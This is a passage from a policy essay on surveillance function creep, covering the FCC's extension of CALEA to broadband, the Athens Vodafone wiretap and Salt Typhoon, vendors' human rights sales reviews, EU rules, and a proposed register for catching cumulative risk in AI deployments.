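In March 2004 the Justice Department, the FBI and the Drug Enforcement Administration made the next big request, asking the FCC to declare that the Act covered broadband and internet telephone calls. In 1994 the House committee had written that internet providers and e-mail services were not subject to the Act.

The regulator declined to do so at once, invited comments, and agreed the following year. It relied on a clause it had never used, which covers a service that replaces "a substantial portion of the local telephone exchange service" if covering it is in the public interest. Some companies argued that the clause covered only a service that had widely displaced the telephone. The FCC's *Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act and Broadband Access and Services* (2005) held that replacing one significant function for an individual subscriber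 was enough. In 1994 people had reached the internet by dialling over a phone line. Broadband had taken over that function, so the Act covered broadband. The same reasoning applied to internet calling services that connect to the ordinary phone network.

The duty covers the transmission of messages but not the storage of e-mail or the hosting of websites, and a café that offers its customers internet access doesn't have to comply.

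I doubt that Koops would call this function creep, because the FCC published its proposal and let critics respond. But the agency presented the change as preserving an ability the police already had, much as EU lawmakers in 2024 described police access to Eurodac as a development of its original purpose. Neither the police nor the FCC had to go back to Congress.

This request was also harder to contest than the punch list. The regulator decided that broadband companies were covered and gave them 18 months to comply, but put off deciding what they would have to build until a later order. FCC (2006) confirmed the deadline of 14 May 2007 and also required the companies to meet its system security rules.

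### Athens, 2004 and 2005

In early 2003, Vodafone Greece, the country's largest mobile phone company, received interception software in a routine upgrade to its Ericsson switches. The new release included the code that copies calls, and a letter from Ericsson mentioned this. Vodafone had not bought the management program in which staff enter warrants, so it had no ordinary way to use the code. *Greek Wiretapping Scandal* (Schneier, 2006) quotes a Wall Street Journal report that an operator had to pay Ericsson millions of dollars for the equipment, software and passwords to activate interception.

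In August 2004, shortly before the Athens Olympics, someone secretly installed software in three of the switches. The software started taps without using the management program and sent a copy of each conversation to a group of "shadow" mobile phones. According to Prevelakis and Spinellis, the intruders tapped about 100 people, including the prime minister and his wife, the ministers of defence, foreign affairs and justice, peace activists, and an employee of the American embassy.

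The intruders hid their work. Ericsson's switches accept new code without restarting, so that calls aren't cut off, and the intruders used this feature to alter 29 of the roughly 1,760 blocks of software. They kept the tapped numbers in their own area of memory instead of the switch's register. They also changed the command that lists running programs so that it left out the interception programs. Entering an ordinary command followed by six spaces turned off the log.

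A faulty update exposed the wiretapping. On 24 January 2005 the intruders changed their software on a fourth switch, which they weren't using to monitor anyone, and text messages from another phone company stopped arriving. The switch reported the failures automatically, and Vodafone asked Ericsson to investigate. Ericsson's engineers found the tapped numbers in the switches' regular memory snapshots, from which they reconstructed the hidden program, about 6,500 lines of code.

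Ericsson told Vodafone about the program on 4 March, and four days later Vodafone's chief executive in Greece ordered staff to remove it. Prevelakis and Spinellis think disabling it alerted the eavesdroppers before the police could trace the shadow phones. But in their own timeline the phones made no calls from 4 March onward, so someone may have warned the eavesdroppers earlier. The eavesdroppers had still not been identified when the article appeared in July 2007. Vodafone's network planning manager in Greece died on 9 March in an apparent suicide, and investigators had not established any link to the eavesdropping.

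Much of the evidence was lost. The switches kept transaction logs for only five days because Vodafone gave priority to billing data, which needed the same storage. An upgrade in July 2005 erased access records, and the company destroyed its visitors' books on the usual schedule during the investigation. The Greek communications privacy authority fined Vodafone €76 million in December 2006.

I think the missing management program matters less than many accounts suggest. Without it, Vodafone had no list of authorised taps to compare with the switch's list. But the intruders had kept their numbers out of the switch's list, so the comparison might have shown nothing wrong. Vodafone ordered the program in October 2005. It could help the company manage legitimate taps, but it would not by itself stop someone who can rewrite the switch's software.

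### Salt Typhoon

In 2024 American officials discovered intrusions into the country's phone networks. They attributed the intrusions, which became known as Salt Typhoon, to hackers affiliated with China. In a joint statement in November, the FBI and CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, said the hackers had stolen customers' call records and accessed the private communications of a small number of people, mostly in government or politics. According to the statement, the hackers had also copied some information that American law enforcement agencies had requested under court orders.

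The last finding suggested that the hackers were after surveillance programmes. ABC News' *Investigation into Chinese hacking reveals 'broad and significant' spying effort, FBI says* mentioned the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, under which American agencies obtain orders to monitor suspected foreign agents. If the hackers obtained the names or numbers in those orders, China could learn, without listening to any calls, which of its agents the Americans were watching.

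In December, however, officials said they thought the hackers had a broader aim of gaining wide access to Americans' information (Fortune, 2024). Officials still did not know how many victims there were or whether the hackers had lost their access. CISA (2024), with American, Australian, Canadian and New Zealand partners, advised phone companies on securing their networks.

Officials had publicly said only that Salt Typhoon copied information about court orders, not that it ran taps through a carrier's interception software. The case is therefore weaker evidence than Athens that an intruder can use a built-in tap, but it is good evidence that records about lawful interception are valuable to intruders.

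### When someone else uses the function

Spinellis recounts in *A Phone Exchange Rootkit* that, after the Athens article appeared, the security researchers Matt Blaze and Steven Bellovin both argued that interception functions built into networks become targets for abuse. The Athens intruders used copying software that Ericsson had already built into the telephone switch and designed to work without disturbing the call. They were able to rewrite the switch, so they could have written this software themselves, and nobody can say how much time Ericsson's version saved them.

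The Athens case also shows the limits of an off switch like the one the FCC required for dialled digits in 2002. An off switch lets a carrier decline to use the function if it doubts that an order is lawful, but it does much less to stop an intruder because the code stays in the network. The Greek intruders used a function that Vodafone had never activated. An AI vendor would take the same risk if it built a search tool for one police force, included it in the software that all customers install, and disabled it for the others. If the vendor hosts the product itself, it can keep the tool off other customers' machines altogether.

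Leaving the function out would be safer but would hinder the police. Prevelakis and Spinellis point out that end-to-end encryption, which banks use for their communications, makes lawful taps very difficult. Encryption that would have kept the prime minister's calls private would also protect a kidnapper's, so a country that wants the police to be able to tap phones has to accept some risk of illegal taps.

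Better records can reduce that risk. Bellovin stressed logging and procedure, and both were poor at Vodafone. But keeping everything gives thieves more to take, as Salt Typhoon suggests. The FCC's *Implementation of the Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act* (1999) ended a requirement that carriers retain the content of intercepted calls or the accompanying call data, which reduced what thieves could take and what auditors could check. A record of who started each tap, and on what authority, is far smaller than the recordings and would be more useful to an auditor.

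The location of the record also matters, because in Athens the intruders controlled the machine that was supposed to record their activity. Prevelakis and Spinellis suggest a separate monitoring computer with its own software. They also point out that Vodafone could have run a statistical search of the call records it already had. This might have revealed the pattern, since the switch called a shadow phone each time a tapped phone was in use. Phone companies already ran this kind of analysis, but their marketing departments did it, to study customers' habits.

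## How vendors review sensitive requests now

Ericsson, whose switches the Athens intruders altered, now checks its sales for the risk that a customer will use the equipment to violate human rights. Microsoft, the network supplier Nokia, and Axon, which makes Tasers and police body cameras, have their own checks. European law also sets some limits that no vendor can waive.

The table compares these checks by what starts a review, what the reviewers can see, whether they can stop a sale or feature, and whether they look again once the customer is using the product.

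| Check | What starts it | What reviewers can see | Can they stop it? | Do they look again? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor's pre-contract review | A proposed sale, or a use that staff report | The vendor's records and the customer's account of its plans | Sometimes | Rarely on a fixed schedule |
| Outside ethics board | The company asks its opinion | What the company shows it | No | Only if the company asks |
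| Telecom supplier's sales screening | A sale that looks risky for its country, customer, purpose or product | The offer and its stated purpose | Depends on the supplier | Mainly when the sale had conditions |
| Human rights impact assessment | The company commissions one | A technology or region as a whole | No | When the company commissions another |
| EU export control | An export of certain surveillance items | The exporter's application and government information | Yes | With each new licence |
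| EU bans on certain AI practices | A prohibited practice | Whatever a regulator can find out | Yes, with fines | The ban always applies |

Function creep mostly happens after a sale, so the last column matters most here, and the vendors' own checks do worst on it.

### Microsoft's reviews

Microsoft has a special review for sensitive uses of AI. Staff must report a planned use if it could affect someone's legal status or life opportunities, cause serious physical or psychological injury, or restrict human rights. In April 2019, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said the company had turned down a California police agency that wanted face recognition in officers' cars and body cameras.

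These triggers work when the purpose is clear from the request, as it was with that one. Unit 8200's archive of phone calls needed more Azure storage, but an order for storage involves no AI, so it might never reach this review.

Microsoft also says it has long run human rights checks on the whole company, particular products and sensitive regions. Those checks didn't stop the unit from building its archive for more than three years. In June, The National's *Microsoft to strengthen human rights governance after review* (2026) reported five changes that Microsoft announced after the Azure investigation.

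| Change | What Microsoft promises | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-contract review of national security work | A more effective review that it can apply efficiently | Which sales count, who can refuse one, and whether existing customers must go through it |
| Security clearances outside the United States | A closer look at how it manages them in certain countries | Which countries, and what staff with clearances may tell head office |
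| Periodic reviews of its policies and how they apply | Attention to new information, such as a growing scope of work | How often, and how much growth is enough |
| Guidance for employees | Better training on what the policies mean and when to raise a question | What happens to the work in the meantime |
| More ways to raise concerns | A new section of its reporting portal, which accepts anonymous reports | Whether a report can pause a project, and how soon someone must answer |

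The periodic reviews come closest to a check for gradual change. But Microsoft has promised only to "reexamine triggers for added due diligence", so a customer whose work expands may still not set off a review. Whether it does depends largely on how the company measures scope. Counting contract amendments would miss a customer that stores more data every month under the same contract, while counting terabytes would flag film studios as often as intelligence agencies.

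Security clearances limit what reviewers at head office can learn. An engineer with a foreign government's clearance may know what a project is for but be legally barred from telling colleagues who lack one. Microsoft intends to keep obeying clearance laws in every country, so its guidance can explain what these employees may report but can't permit them to report more.

Within those limits, the reporting channel is an improvement, and IBM's engineers on the New York project apparently had nothing like it. Trusted Technology, a separate group at Microsoft, now follows up on reports and passes them to teams that can act. The channel still relies on someone recognising that a routine task, such as raising a storage limit, is worth reporting.

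The biggest omission is who can refuse a request. Microsoft has shown that it can judge requests individually. In the weeks after the attacks of 7 October 2023, it approved some of the Israeli government's requests for emergency help in rescuing hostages and denied others. It treated this help as an exception to its commercial agreements and gave it "significant oversight". The defence ministry's ordinary use of Azure fell under a standard commercial relationship, and the 2026 changes don't establish whether such a customer will now get similar attention.

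Some vagueness is defensible, because a customer that knew the exact threshold for a review could split its orders to stay below it. That reason doesn't apply to naming the office that can refuse a sale or publishing the number of refusals. The plan gives a date only for training on the reporting channel, which is scheduled for the financial year that began in July 2026. Microsoft also plans to report progress in its annual human rights report, and outsiders will have to rely on that account. In December 2025 shareholders rejected a proposal to make the company assess how well its human rights checks work, according to Ynetnews' *Microsoft changes its human rights policy*.

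IHRB's *Business responsibility in the Israeli-Palestine conflict* measures companies against the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, the main international standard for corporate conduct, which calls for closer checks in conflict zones. By that standard, Microsoft should have examined a military intelligence customer in Israel more closely before any journalist made an allegation. Microsoft now acknowledges that it could strengthen its ongoing checks in such areas.

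### How telecom suppliers screen sales

Nokia's checks began after a sale to Iran. In 2008 Nokia Siemens Networks, a joint venture that Nokia later took over, supplied the country's main telephone company with a monitoring centre, which receives and stores tapped calls for the authorities. The company sold its monitoring business in March 2009, but it faced heavy criticism after the disputed election that June, when the government arrested many protesters and journalists. It then adopted a human rights policy and began to review sales for possible misuse.

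Ericsson faced similar questions in 2011, when Bloomberg News reported that it was among the companies that had marketed or supplied equipment that Iranian security agencies would have access to. It is less clear how much those reports shaped its current process, which it calls Sensitive Business.

Nokia (2025), the company's current human rights policy, excludes what the joint venture sold to Iran. Nokia will supply interception functions that meet international standards to customers legally required to have them, but not technology that stores, processes or analyses the intercepted data. An engineer can apply the limit on technology without knowing anything about the customer. A general-purpose AI vendor can't easily adopt a similar limit, because the transcription, search and summaries it sells to everyone are all forms of analysis.

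Other parts of the policy have loosened. The earlier version (Nokia, 2023) ruled out direct business with intelligence agencies on active surveillance or interception, and described Nokia's defence products as designed for non-lethal purposes. The 2025 policy contains neither statement. Its ban on storing and analysing intercepted data still excludes much of the same work for intelligence agencies, but nothing replaces the description of defence products as non-lethal. Nokia can rewrite its own limits, as Google did when it dropped its pledge on surveillance. A reviewer who compares each sale with the current policy may therefore approve one that a reviewer would have refused two years earlier.

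Nokia and Ericsson both begin their reviews with the sale. Nokia considers the country's human rights record, the type of customer and the intended use, and takes its country ratings from an outside firm. Sales approval requires this check, and a council of senior managers can deny a risky sale, according to Nokia (2026). Ericsson considers the same three factors and the personal data the product may process. It screens every sales opportunity, and specialists assess those that raise concerns. In 2025 its reviews covered about 22% of the deals it proposed to customers.

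Unlike Microsoft, both suppliers have published results. Nokia's come from Nokia's *Norwegian Transparency Act Statement* (2024), which gives percentages but no totals.

| | Cases | No conditions | Conditions | Refused or advised against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nokia, 2023 | Not given | 63% | 33% | 4% |
| Ericsson, 2023 | 895 | 28% | 71% | 0.8% (7 cases) |
| Ericsson, 2024 | 1,081 | 25% | 75% | 0.2% (2 cases) |
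| Ericsson, 2025 | 1,244 | 25% | 74% | 0.5% (6 cases) |

Over three years, Ericsson's reviewers advised against 15 of 3,220 cases, or about one in 215. Nokia's rate in 2023 was five times Ericsson's, but the two companies could have applied the same standard if Nokia investigated only the most worrying sales and Ericsson also reviewed milder ones. A low rate may also mean that sales staff have learned not to propose deals that would fail review.

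The conditions reviewers set therefore matter more than their refusals, and some are substantial. In 2025 an operator wanted a mobile network with functions to collect, correlate and store data on subscribers for the authorities. Ericsson's reviewers recommended selling the network without those functions. In another case, they recommended requiring a valid warrant before authorities could get access through a connected product. They also advised against adding public-security communications to a network in a politically unstable place, because they saw no workable way to reduce the risk.

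Ericsson's reviewers seem to have lost authority. According to the company's report for 2021, sales teams needed approval before going ahead, and could be rejected. In 2025 the reviewers only made recommendations, and the sales organisation decided. Ericsson also renamed the outcomes, changing "Rejected" to "Advised against". Particularly sensitive cases may go to a risk committee, and the company monitors whether sales teams follow the advice. But its table counts only recommendations, so it doesn't show whether any of the six deals went ahead anyway.

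One of Nokia's published examples handles later changes better. Nokia's *Human rights* describes a government in an extreme-risk country that asked for a private network with an enhanced surveillance feature. Reviewers checked whether the network could connect to public ones and whether the government could use the feature for other purposes. Nokia approved the sale but limited its scope and required a new review if anything material changed.

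That condition addresses function creep directly, but someone has to notice when the use changes. Nokia rarely operates the networks it sells, so it may hear of a new use only if the customer asks for more equipment or support. Ericsson runs some networks for its customers, and in 2025 it set up a dedicated channel for analysing requests to use those networks in ways that might harm human rights. A vendor that hosts its AI model is in a similar position to Ericsson, since it operates the product every day.

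In another Nokia case, the company removed a riskier capability from the standard product after staff raised a concern during development. Customers who want it must ask, and Nokia can then review them. This avoids the weakness of the Athens switches, which came with interception code that Vodafone had never activated. It also interrupts the path IBM's skin-tone search took from a police project to a product for sale.

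Nokia and Ericsson also belong to the Global Network Initiative, a group that includes companies, campaigners, investors and academics and has independent assessors examine its member companies. Nokia recently passed its latest assessment, and the assessor, AWO, praised its "strong human rights culture". To pass, Nokia had to show good-faith efforts that improved over time. Assessors look at policies and a selection of cases, so they can find a badly run process but are unlikely to find a single sale that went wrong.

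### Axon's ethics board

Axon asked its outside AI ethics board, chaired by the law professor Barry Friedman, for advice before building any face-matching products. The board studied face recognition for a year and concluded in 2019 that the technology was not reliable enough for body cameras and performed unequally across races and genders. It asked Axon not to develop face-matching products, and Axon agreed, according to the Policing Project's *First Report of the Axon AI Ethics Board*.

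The arrangement broke down in 2022 over a drone that carries a Taser. Axon had asked the board about a narrow pilot study, and the board voted 8–4 against it, according to AI News. A few weeks later, after mass shootings in Buffalo and Uvalde, Axon announced a much larger plan to place the drones at possible targets of such attacks, surrounded by cameras streaming live video. Friedman said in The Markup's *Axon's Ethics Board Resigned Over Taser-Armed Drones* (2023) that he had begged Rick Smith, Axon's chief executive, to consult the board first, as its operating principles required.

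Nine of the 12 members of Axon's AI ethics board resigned on 6 June 2022, and Axon halted its Taser drone project. Rick Smith had argued that the idea belonged in the public debate about school safety, according to MPR News' *Axon halts plans for Taser drone as 9 on ethics board resign* (2022). The members who resigned wrote in the Policing Project's *Statement of Resigning Axon AI Ethics Board Members* (2022) that they had joined believing they could influence the company, and that for a time they had. The board could only advise, and Axon had rejected its advice before. Its only means of pressure was publicity, which the members used up by resigning. Axon later bought a maker of military drones.

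Its replacement, the Ethics and Equity Advisory Council, evaluates a limited number of early-stage products each year, according to Axon's *Our commitment to responsible innovation*. Axon can therefore cite an ethics council when it launches a product that the council never evaluated.

Face recognition returned in December 2025, when police in Edmonton, Canada, began a trial with Axon body cameras. The cameras searched for about 7,000 people, according to an Associated Press report in Sentinel Colorado. Police1 reports that the list included 6,341 people and a separate group of 724 with at least one serious criminal warrant. About 50 officers wore the cameras. They didn't learn of matches during their shifts, and the police planned to check the results for accuracy at the station.

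Axon called the trial early field research, not a product launch. Rick Smith (2025) wrote in *Exploring the future of responsible facial recognition on body-worn cameras* that Axon had paused on face recognition in 2019 because the technology wasn't ready, even though "Agencies wanted it", and was now resuming its evaluation. EFF notes that Axon kept researching face recognition after the pause.

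A trial in which no officer acts on a match is a careful way to measure accuracy. Accuracy was also the board's main ground for objecting to face recognition, so its advice would weaken as the software improved. But a camera that reliably recognises everyone who walks past is a more powerful surveillance tool than one that often fails. If the board had also objected to scanning passers-by who are suspected of nothing, better software would not have resolved that objection.

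Gideon Christian, a legal scholar at the University of Calgary, argued in the *Edmonton Journal* that police were adapting cameras meant to watch officers on the public's behalf to watch the public instead. Biometric Update's *Edmonton police failed to get approval for FRT trial* reports that the police lacked the approval of Alberta's privacy commissioner. Its *Corsight revealed as facial recognition supplier for Canadian police bodycam trial* reports that the algorithm came from another company, Corsight AI, and that a fault stopped the matching for a week. A vendor can therefore easily get around its promise not to develop a feature if it can buy the feature from another company.

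In October 2026 Axon announced its next camera, the Body 5, which has 25 times the AI processing power of earlier models. The Pro version has enough memory to run several AI tools at once. Axon (2026) says the extra power will support current and future AI features, and doesn't mention face recognition. A reviewer would have little reason to object to a faster processor, but it removes a practical obstacle to analysing faces on the camera itself.

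Axon is also adding Escalation Detection, which looks for signs of conflict while a body camera is recording and alerts a person, who then watches the live video. It resembles Flock's abandoned Distress Detection but is narrower, since Flock's microphones listen to the street all day. In its announcement, Axon says the ethics council exists to help it develop technology responsibly, but it reports no opinion from the council on this feature.

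### Human rights impact assessments

A human rights impact assessment examines how a company's technology or business could harm people and what the company should do about it. Outside experts usually carry out Microsoft's formal assessments. The company has published summaries of its assessments, including one on generative AI in 2025.

A longer example is Ericsson's *5G human rights assessment* (2021), a study of fifth-generation mobile networks that runs to more than 60 pages. It covers Ericsson's own operations, its suppliers, the phone companies that buy its equipment, its involvement with governments and the wider effects on society. The risks it identifies include government surveillance, the loss of privacy through connected devices, and automation. It proposes measures for Ericsson and the rest of the industry. Ericsson then used it to raise awareness and talk with outside groups.

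This kind of study can examine the combined effect of a technology across many customers, which sales reviewers rarely see, and can do so before any customer makes a request. But it can't stop a sale, because it covers a technology in general and leaves particular customers to other checks. The 5G study includes a chapter on Sensitive Business, Ericsson's process for reviewing individual deals, so the company at least linked its general findings to that process.

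Assessments also go out of date, and faster for AI than for phone networks. Microsoft's 2025 study of generative AI came out before Desai and colleagues showed that a model could identify the author of an anonymous review from a single text. A company that reassesses every few years will probably find that customers have been using the newer abilities for some time.

### European rules on exports and banned practices

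The reviews described so far are voluntary, or nearly so, but two European laws set minimum limits. Regulation 2021/821, in force since September 2021, controls exports of dual-use items, meaning goods, software and technology with both civilian and military uses. It includes rules on cyber-surveillance items, which it defines as those "specially designed" for covert surveillance of people through information and telecommunication systems.

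Exporters always need a licence for the items on the EU's control list, which includes certain equipment for intercepting mobile calls and software for running spyware. For other cyber-surveillance items, the rule depends on what the exporter knows:

| Situation | What happens |
|---|---|
| The authorities warn the exporter that the item may serve internal repression or serious violations of human rights or humanitarian law | The exporter needs a licence |
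| The exporter learns from its own checks that the buyer intends such a use | It must tell the authorities, who decide whether it needs a licence |
| The exporter only suspects such a use | A member state may choose to require a licence |

Under the rule on the exporter's own checks, a vendor whose internal review finds that a product is intended for repression is legally required to report it. This gives vendors a reason not to check, since a vendor that never looks has nothing to report. In October 2024 the European Commission published non-binding guidelines that urge exporters to study the product's capabilities, the buyer and the likely use before each sale.

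General-purpose AI mostly falls outside the definition. According to the guidelines, an item must have been designed mainly for covert surveillance, though it may have other uses. An office transcription service doesn't meet that test, even if a secret police force buys it, and neither does ordinary cloud storage. It is also unclear whether letting a foreign customer use a model on the vendor's servers counts as an export, because the customer receives the model's answers but not the software.

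The EU's AI Act covers products sold or used within the EU. Its list of banned practices has applied since 2 February 2025, and a company that breaks a ban can face a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Several of the bans concern surveillance:

| Banned practice | Main limit or exception |
|---|---|
| Building face recognition databases by scraping images indiscriminately from the internet or security cameras | None for the police |
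| Predicting that someone will commit a crime solely from profiling or personality traits | Tools that support a human assessment based on facts linked to a crime |
| Inferring race, political opinions, religion or sexual orientation from biometric data | Some sorting of images and other biometric data by law enforcement |
| Live face recognition by police in public places | Searches for victims and missing people, imminent threats to life or of terrorism, and suspects in listed serious crimes |
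| Scoring people on their behaviour or character so that they suffer unrelated or disproportionate treatment | Ordinary assessments for a specific lawful purpose |

The law enforcement exception to the ban on inferring race might cover IBM's search by ethnicity, which would otherwise seem a clear breach. A European police force that wanted to identify people live with body cameras would need a national law that allows it and, except in urgent cases, advance approval from a court or independent authority. It would also have to limit the watch list to people who fit an exception. If it recorded the video and searched it later, the ban on live identification would not apply, but the Act still treats such searches as high-risk.

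No ban mentions the mass analysis of calls, messages or purchased records. Most bans cover faces and other biometric data, which were the main worry about AI surveillance when the Commission proposed the law in 2021. A system that read a whole population's messages and scored each person's loyalty might break the ban on social scoring, but only if the scores led to the kind of treatment the ban describes. An agency that used the system only to search the messages would probably not break that ban.

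The Act also excludes AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether by a public agency or a private company. But if an intelligence agency passes its system to the police for ordinary criminal investigations, the Act applies to that use. A vendor that sells the same model to a ministry, a police force and an intelligence agency can therefore have duties under the Act for two of these customers but not the third. It has to know how each customer uses the model to tell which rules apply.

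The two laws leave a gap. A European company could sell a language model to a foreign intelligence agency to transcribe and search a country's phone calls. The export rules would probably not apply, because nobody designed the model specially for surveillance. The AI Act would not apply if the agency used the model only abroad, and its national security exclusion would cover the agency anyway. Unless a national law or a sanction prohibited the sale, only the company's own review could stop it.

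## A review that could catch gradual change

Microsoft, Nokia and Ericsson mostly review one sale or one request at a time, so a customer can pass every check and still end up with a product that nobody would have approved as a whole.

### How small approvals add up

Suppose a vendor scores each requested feature for the risk it adds and approves everything below a limit, t. After n approvals, the added risk can be almost n × t, even though every decision followed the rule. In this illustration, the limit is 3, and managers would refuse any product whose total exceeded 8.

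| Request from one police customer | Risk added | Below the limit of 3? | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search video by clothing | 2 | Yes | 2 |
| Keep footage for a year instead of a month | 2 | Yes | 4 |
| Follow a figure from one camera to the next | 2 | Yes | 6 |
| Send alerts to officers' phones | 2 | Yes | 8 |
| Connect the vehicle register | 2 | Yes | 10 |

All five pass, and the total is 10. The fifth request looked no worse than the first to the person who approved it. Real risks don't come in whole numbers, and two reviewers would score the same feature differently, but the same problem arises whenever small risks accumulate and nobody adds them up.

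A stricter limit on each request doesn't help much. To keep the total for n requests under a ceiling of 8, the limit has to be 8 ÷ n or lower. For five requests that is 1.6, and the vendor would refuse all five, even when a customer asks only for longer storage. For 40 requests it is 0.2, and the vendor would refuse almost everything.

Adding the scores also understates the problem, because features interact. The vehicle register lets officers put a name to a car and often to its driver. Suppose that once the footage leads to named people, each of the other four features carries a risk of 4 instead of 2. The total is then 2 + (4 × 4) = 18. More generally:

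total risk = sum of the separate risks + sum of the extra risks from each pair of features

Five features form ten possible pairs, and a reviewer who considers each request separately checks none of them. The register scores 2 in the table, but connecting it last raises the total from 8 to 18. A vendor may also add this kind of link without a customer asking for it, since Lermen and colleagues showed that a language model can match records that share no identifier.

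Large organisations can lose sight of such totals without anyone hiding them. The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this "structural secrecy" in her explanation of the decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger. In Zhu's (2026) summary of her account in *Silent Revision*, specialisation prevents any part of an organisation from seeing all its deviations together. At a vendor, for example, the engineer who adds storage may never meet the lawyer who loosens a clause.

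Lawmakers have left the same gap. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) examines how European and American rules treat advanced models that companies use internally. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI makes a company reassess a model after material changes, and California and New York let companies write their own criteria for what counts as a substantial change. In Kwon and Casper's example, a company assesses a system in January and adjusts it daily through February. By March its abilities may be very different, yet the company can call each adjustment immaterial. A version that a vendor maintains for one ministry probably changes more slowly, but its changes could escape review in the same way, and almost as few outsiders can observe it.

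### A register and seven questions

To keep a running total, a vendor needs a record of each sensitive deployment's starting point. For each deployment, a register would state the customer, the purpose the customer gave, what the vendor permitted, what the model could do, what data it could read and how much it could process. The register would then list every later change, with its date, who asked for it and who approved it. It would also list model upgrades, because they change what the product can do for every customer. The vendor would keep a similar register for its standard product.

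Engineers already keep comparable records for safety. One example is the safety case, an evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) recommends updating the case after every retraining, data refresh and new tool, since each can invalidate earlier evidence, and dating the evidence so that people can trace it to earlier versions.

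Staff then need a quick way to decide which requests deserve a closer review. US federal agencies have had one for their own databases since 2003, when the White House budget office issued *OMB Guidance for Implementing the Privacy Provisions of the E-Government Act* (Bolten, 2003). The guidance told agencies to carry out or update a privacy impact assessment, a written analysis of how a system handles personal information, whenever a change creates new privacy risks. It gives nine examples of such changes, some of which translate directly into questions for a vendor.

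| Question about the request | Example | Closest match in Bolten's list |
|---|---|---|
| Does it identify people? | Name the author of an unsigned letter | Making anonymous records identifiable |
| Does it link records? | Join phone bills to a vehicle register | Merging or matching databases, or adding bought ones |
| Does it search for people? | Find everyone wearing a red coat | New technology that opens several data stores |
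| Does it track people? | Follow a car between cameras | None |
| Does it score people? | Rank benefit claimants by suspicion | None |
| Does it raise the volume? | Store ten times as many recordings | None |
| Does it relax a limit? | Make the model decline less often | None |

A "yes" to any question would send the request to a reviewer. Sales staff and engineers can answer most of them in minutes, because the questions are about the product, not the customer's intentions. Bolten's list has no entry for data volume, perhaps because adding storage seemed purely technical in 2003. Unit 8200's archive of phone calls shows why a vendor's list needs an entry for volume.

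A vendor should not copy two of Bolten's exemptions. He exempted national security systems, whose operators include the customers most likely to ask for surveillance. He also exempted occasional queries to a commercial database with existing technology, assuming these were small, but an AI agent can now make thousands of them in an afternoon.

Agencies can also do the assessment late. The Department of Homeland Security launched the new SAVE in May 2025, but its internal privacy assessments date from July and September. A vendor could prevent this by refusing to release a flagged feature until the reviewer's decision is in the register.

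### How much work the questions create

Suppose that a vendor receives 2,000 feature requests a year, of which 40 are sensitive. The seven questions, as busy staff answer them, catch 90% of the sensitive requests and wrongly flag 5% of the rest:

40 × 0.90 = 36 sensitive requests flagged

1,960 × 0.05 = 98 ordinary requests flagged

36 + 98 = 134 requests to review

134 × 8 hours = 1,072 hours a year

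The filter misses four sensitive requests. If a full-time reviewer works about 1,600 hours a year, reviewing the requests it flags would take two-thirds of one person's time. Reviewing all 2,000 requests would take 16,000 hours, or ten people. These inputs are assumptions, since no vendor publishes such figures.

About 73% of the flagged requests would be harmless, and reviewers who mostly see harmless requests may start to approve them by habit. A looser filter makes that worse. If staff caught 39 of the 40 but flagged 15% of the ordinary requests, reviewers would have 333 cases and 2,664 hours of work. Each of the three extra catches would take about 530 more hours of review.

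Those hours are probably better spent reviewing past requests, because a later review can still catch one that the filter missed. If a customer makes five sensitive requests and the filter independently has a 10% chance of missing each, it will miss all five only once in 100,000 times. A reviewer who gets any one of them would open the register and see the other four. But real misses tend to cluster. Staff who think storage is harmless will make the same mistake on all five requests, so the vendor also needs a check that doesn't depend on their answers.

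### Comparing the product with its first version

Medical device regulation has the clearest published rule for catching gradual change. In the United States, makers of many kinds of medical device must file a notice, called a 510(k), to show that the device is substantially equivalent to one already legally on sale. The Food and Drug Administration's *Deciding When to Submit a 510(k) for a Software Change* (2017) advises makers who later change the software to assess simultaneous changes both separately and together, and to compare the changed device with the one the agency last cleared rather than with the latest release. If the cumulative effect crosses the threshold for a new notice, the maker should file one that also describes relevant smaller changes that needed no filing at the time.

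Under this rule, the vendor would add up the police customer's risk since the last full review and hold another when the sum passes 3, while still checking the overall total against the ceiling of 8. The second request takes the sum to 4, which triggers a full review and restarts the count. The fourth request triggers another. The fifth would take the overall total to 10, so the vendor refuses it. The old rule approved all five requests. If reviewers also score the pairs, they would refuse sooner.

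The total change matters because each device the FDA clears becomes a new point of comparison, so a maker can change a device a great deal through several approved steps. This may be acceptable for a drug infusion pump, since each new notice must also account for relevant earlier changes. At a vendor, the people who approved the last version may treat it as normal, much as EU lawmakers came to describe police access to Eurodac as a development of its original purpose. Safety cases have a similar weakness when they rely on each version matching the one before, because small tolerated losses can add up to a large one.

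A yearly cumulative review wouldn't depend on staff flagging anything. If a vendor has 50 deployments with police, military, immigration and intelligence customers, and reviewing each takes 16 hours, the reviews add 800 hours a year. With the flagged requests, the total is 1,872 hours, a little more than one full-time job.

### When the customer, the data or the purpose changes

A sale to a new customer, a new source of data (especially bought records) or a new purpose should start a new review, however small the technical work is. A new customer matters because a feature that is tolerable in one city may be dangerous in another.

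European law already treats a changed purpose this way for high-risk AI, which includes many systems for policing and border control. According to *Update Opacity* (2026), a paper on how to govern AI systems that keep changing, changing the purpose a system was assessed for counts as a "substantial modification" under the AI Act. The system then needs a new conformity assessment, which checks that it meets the Act's requirements. An unplanned change that affects compliance can also require a new assessment.

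However, the rule won't help soon. The Digital Omnibus on AI, which amended and simplified the Act, applied from 27 July 2026, according to Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026). The law firm Arthur Cox reports that the high-risk duties for biometrics, law enforcement and migration moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027.

A vendor can notice a new purpose only if the register states the old one. "Any lawful use" can't serve as that purpose, because no later lawful use would count as a change. If the customer won't be more specific, the vendor can at least record the uses it knew of at the sale.

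Audits also need explicit conditions. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for outside checks on leading AI companies, recommends that each certificate name the model version, safety settings and form of deployment it covers, and the changes that would require another evaluation. It also says experts don't yet agree on how large a change must be to require one. Vendors will have to choose their own thresholds at first and correct them with experience.

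### Watching the records a vendor may see

Customers can change what they do without making a request, so a vendor also has to watch how they use the product. It can often do this without reading their files, because bills and system logs usually record how much a customer stores and transcribes and how many staff have accounts.

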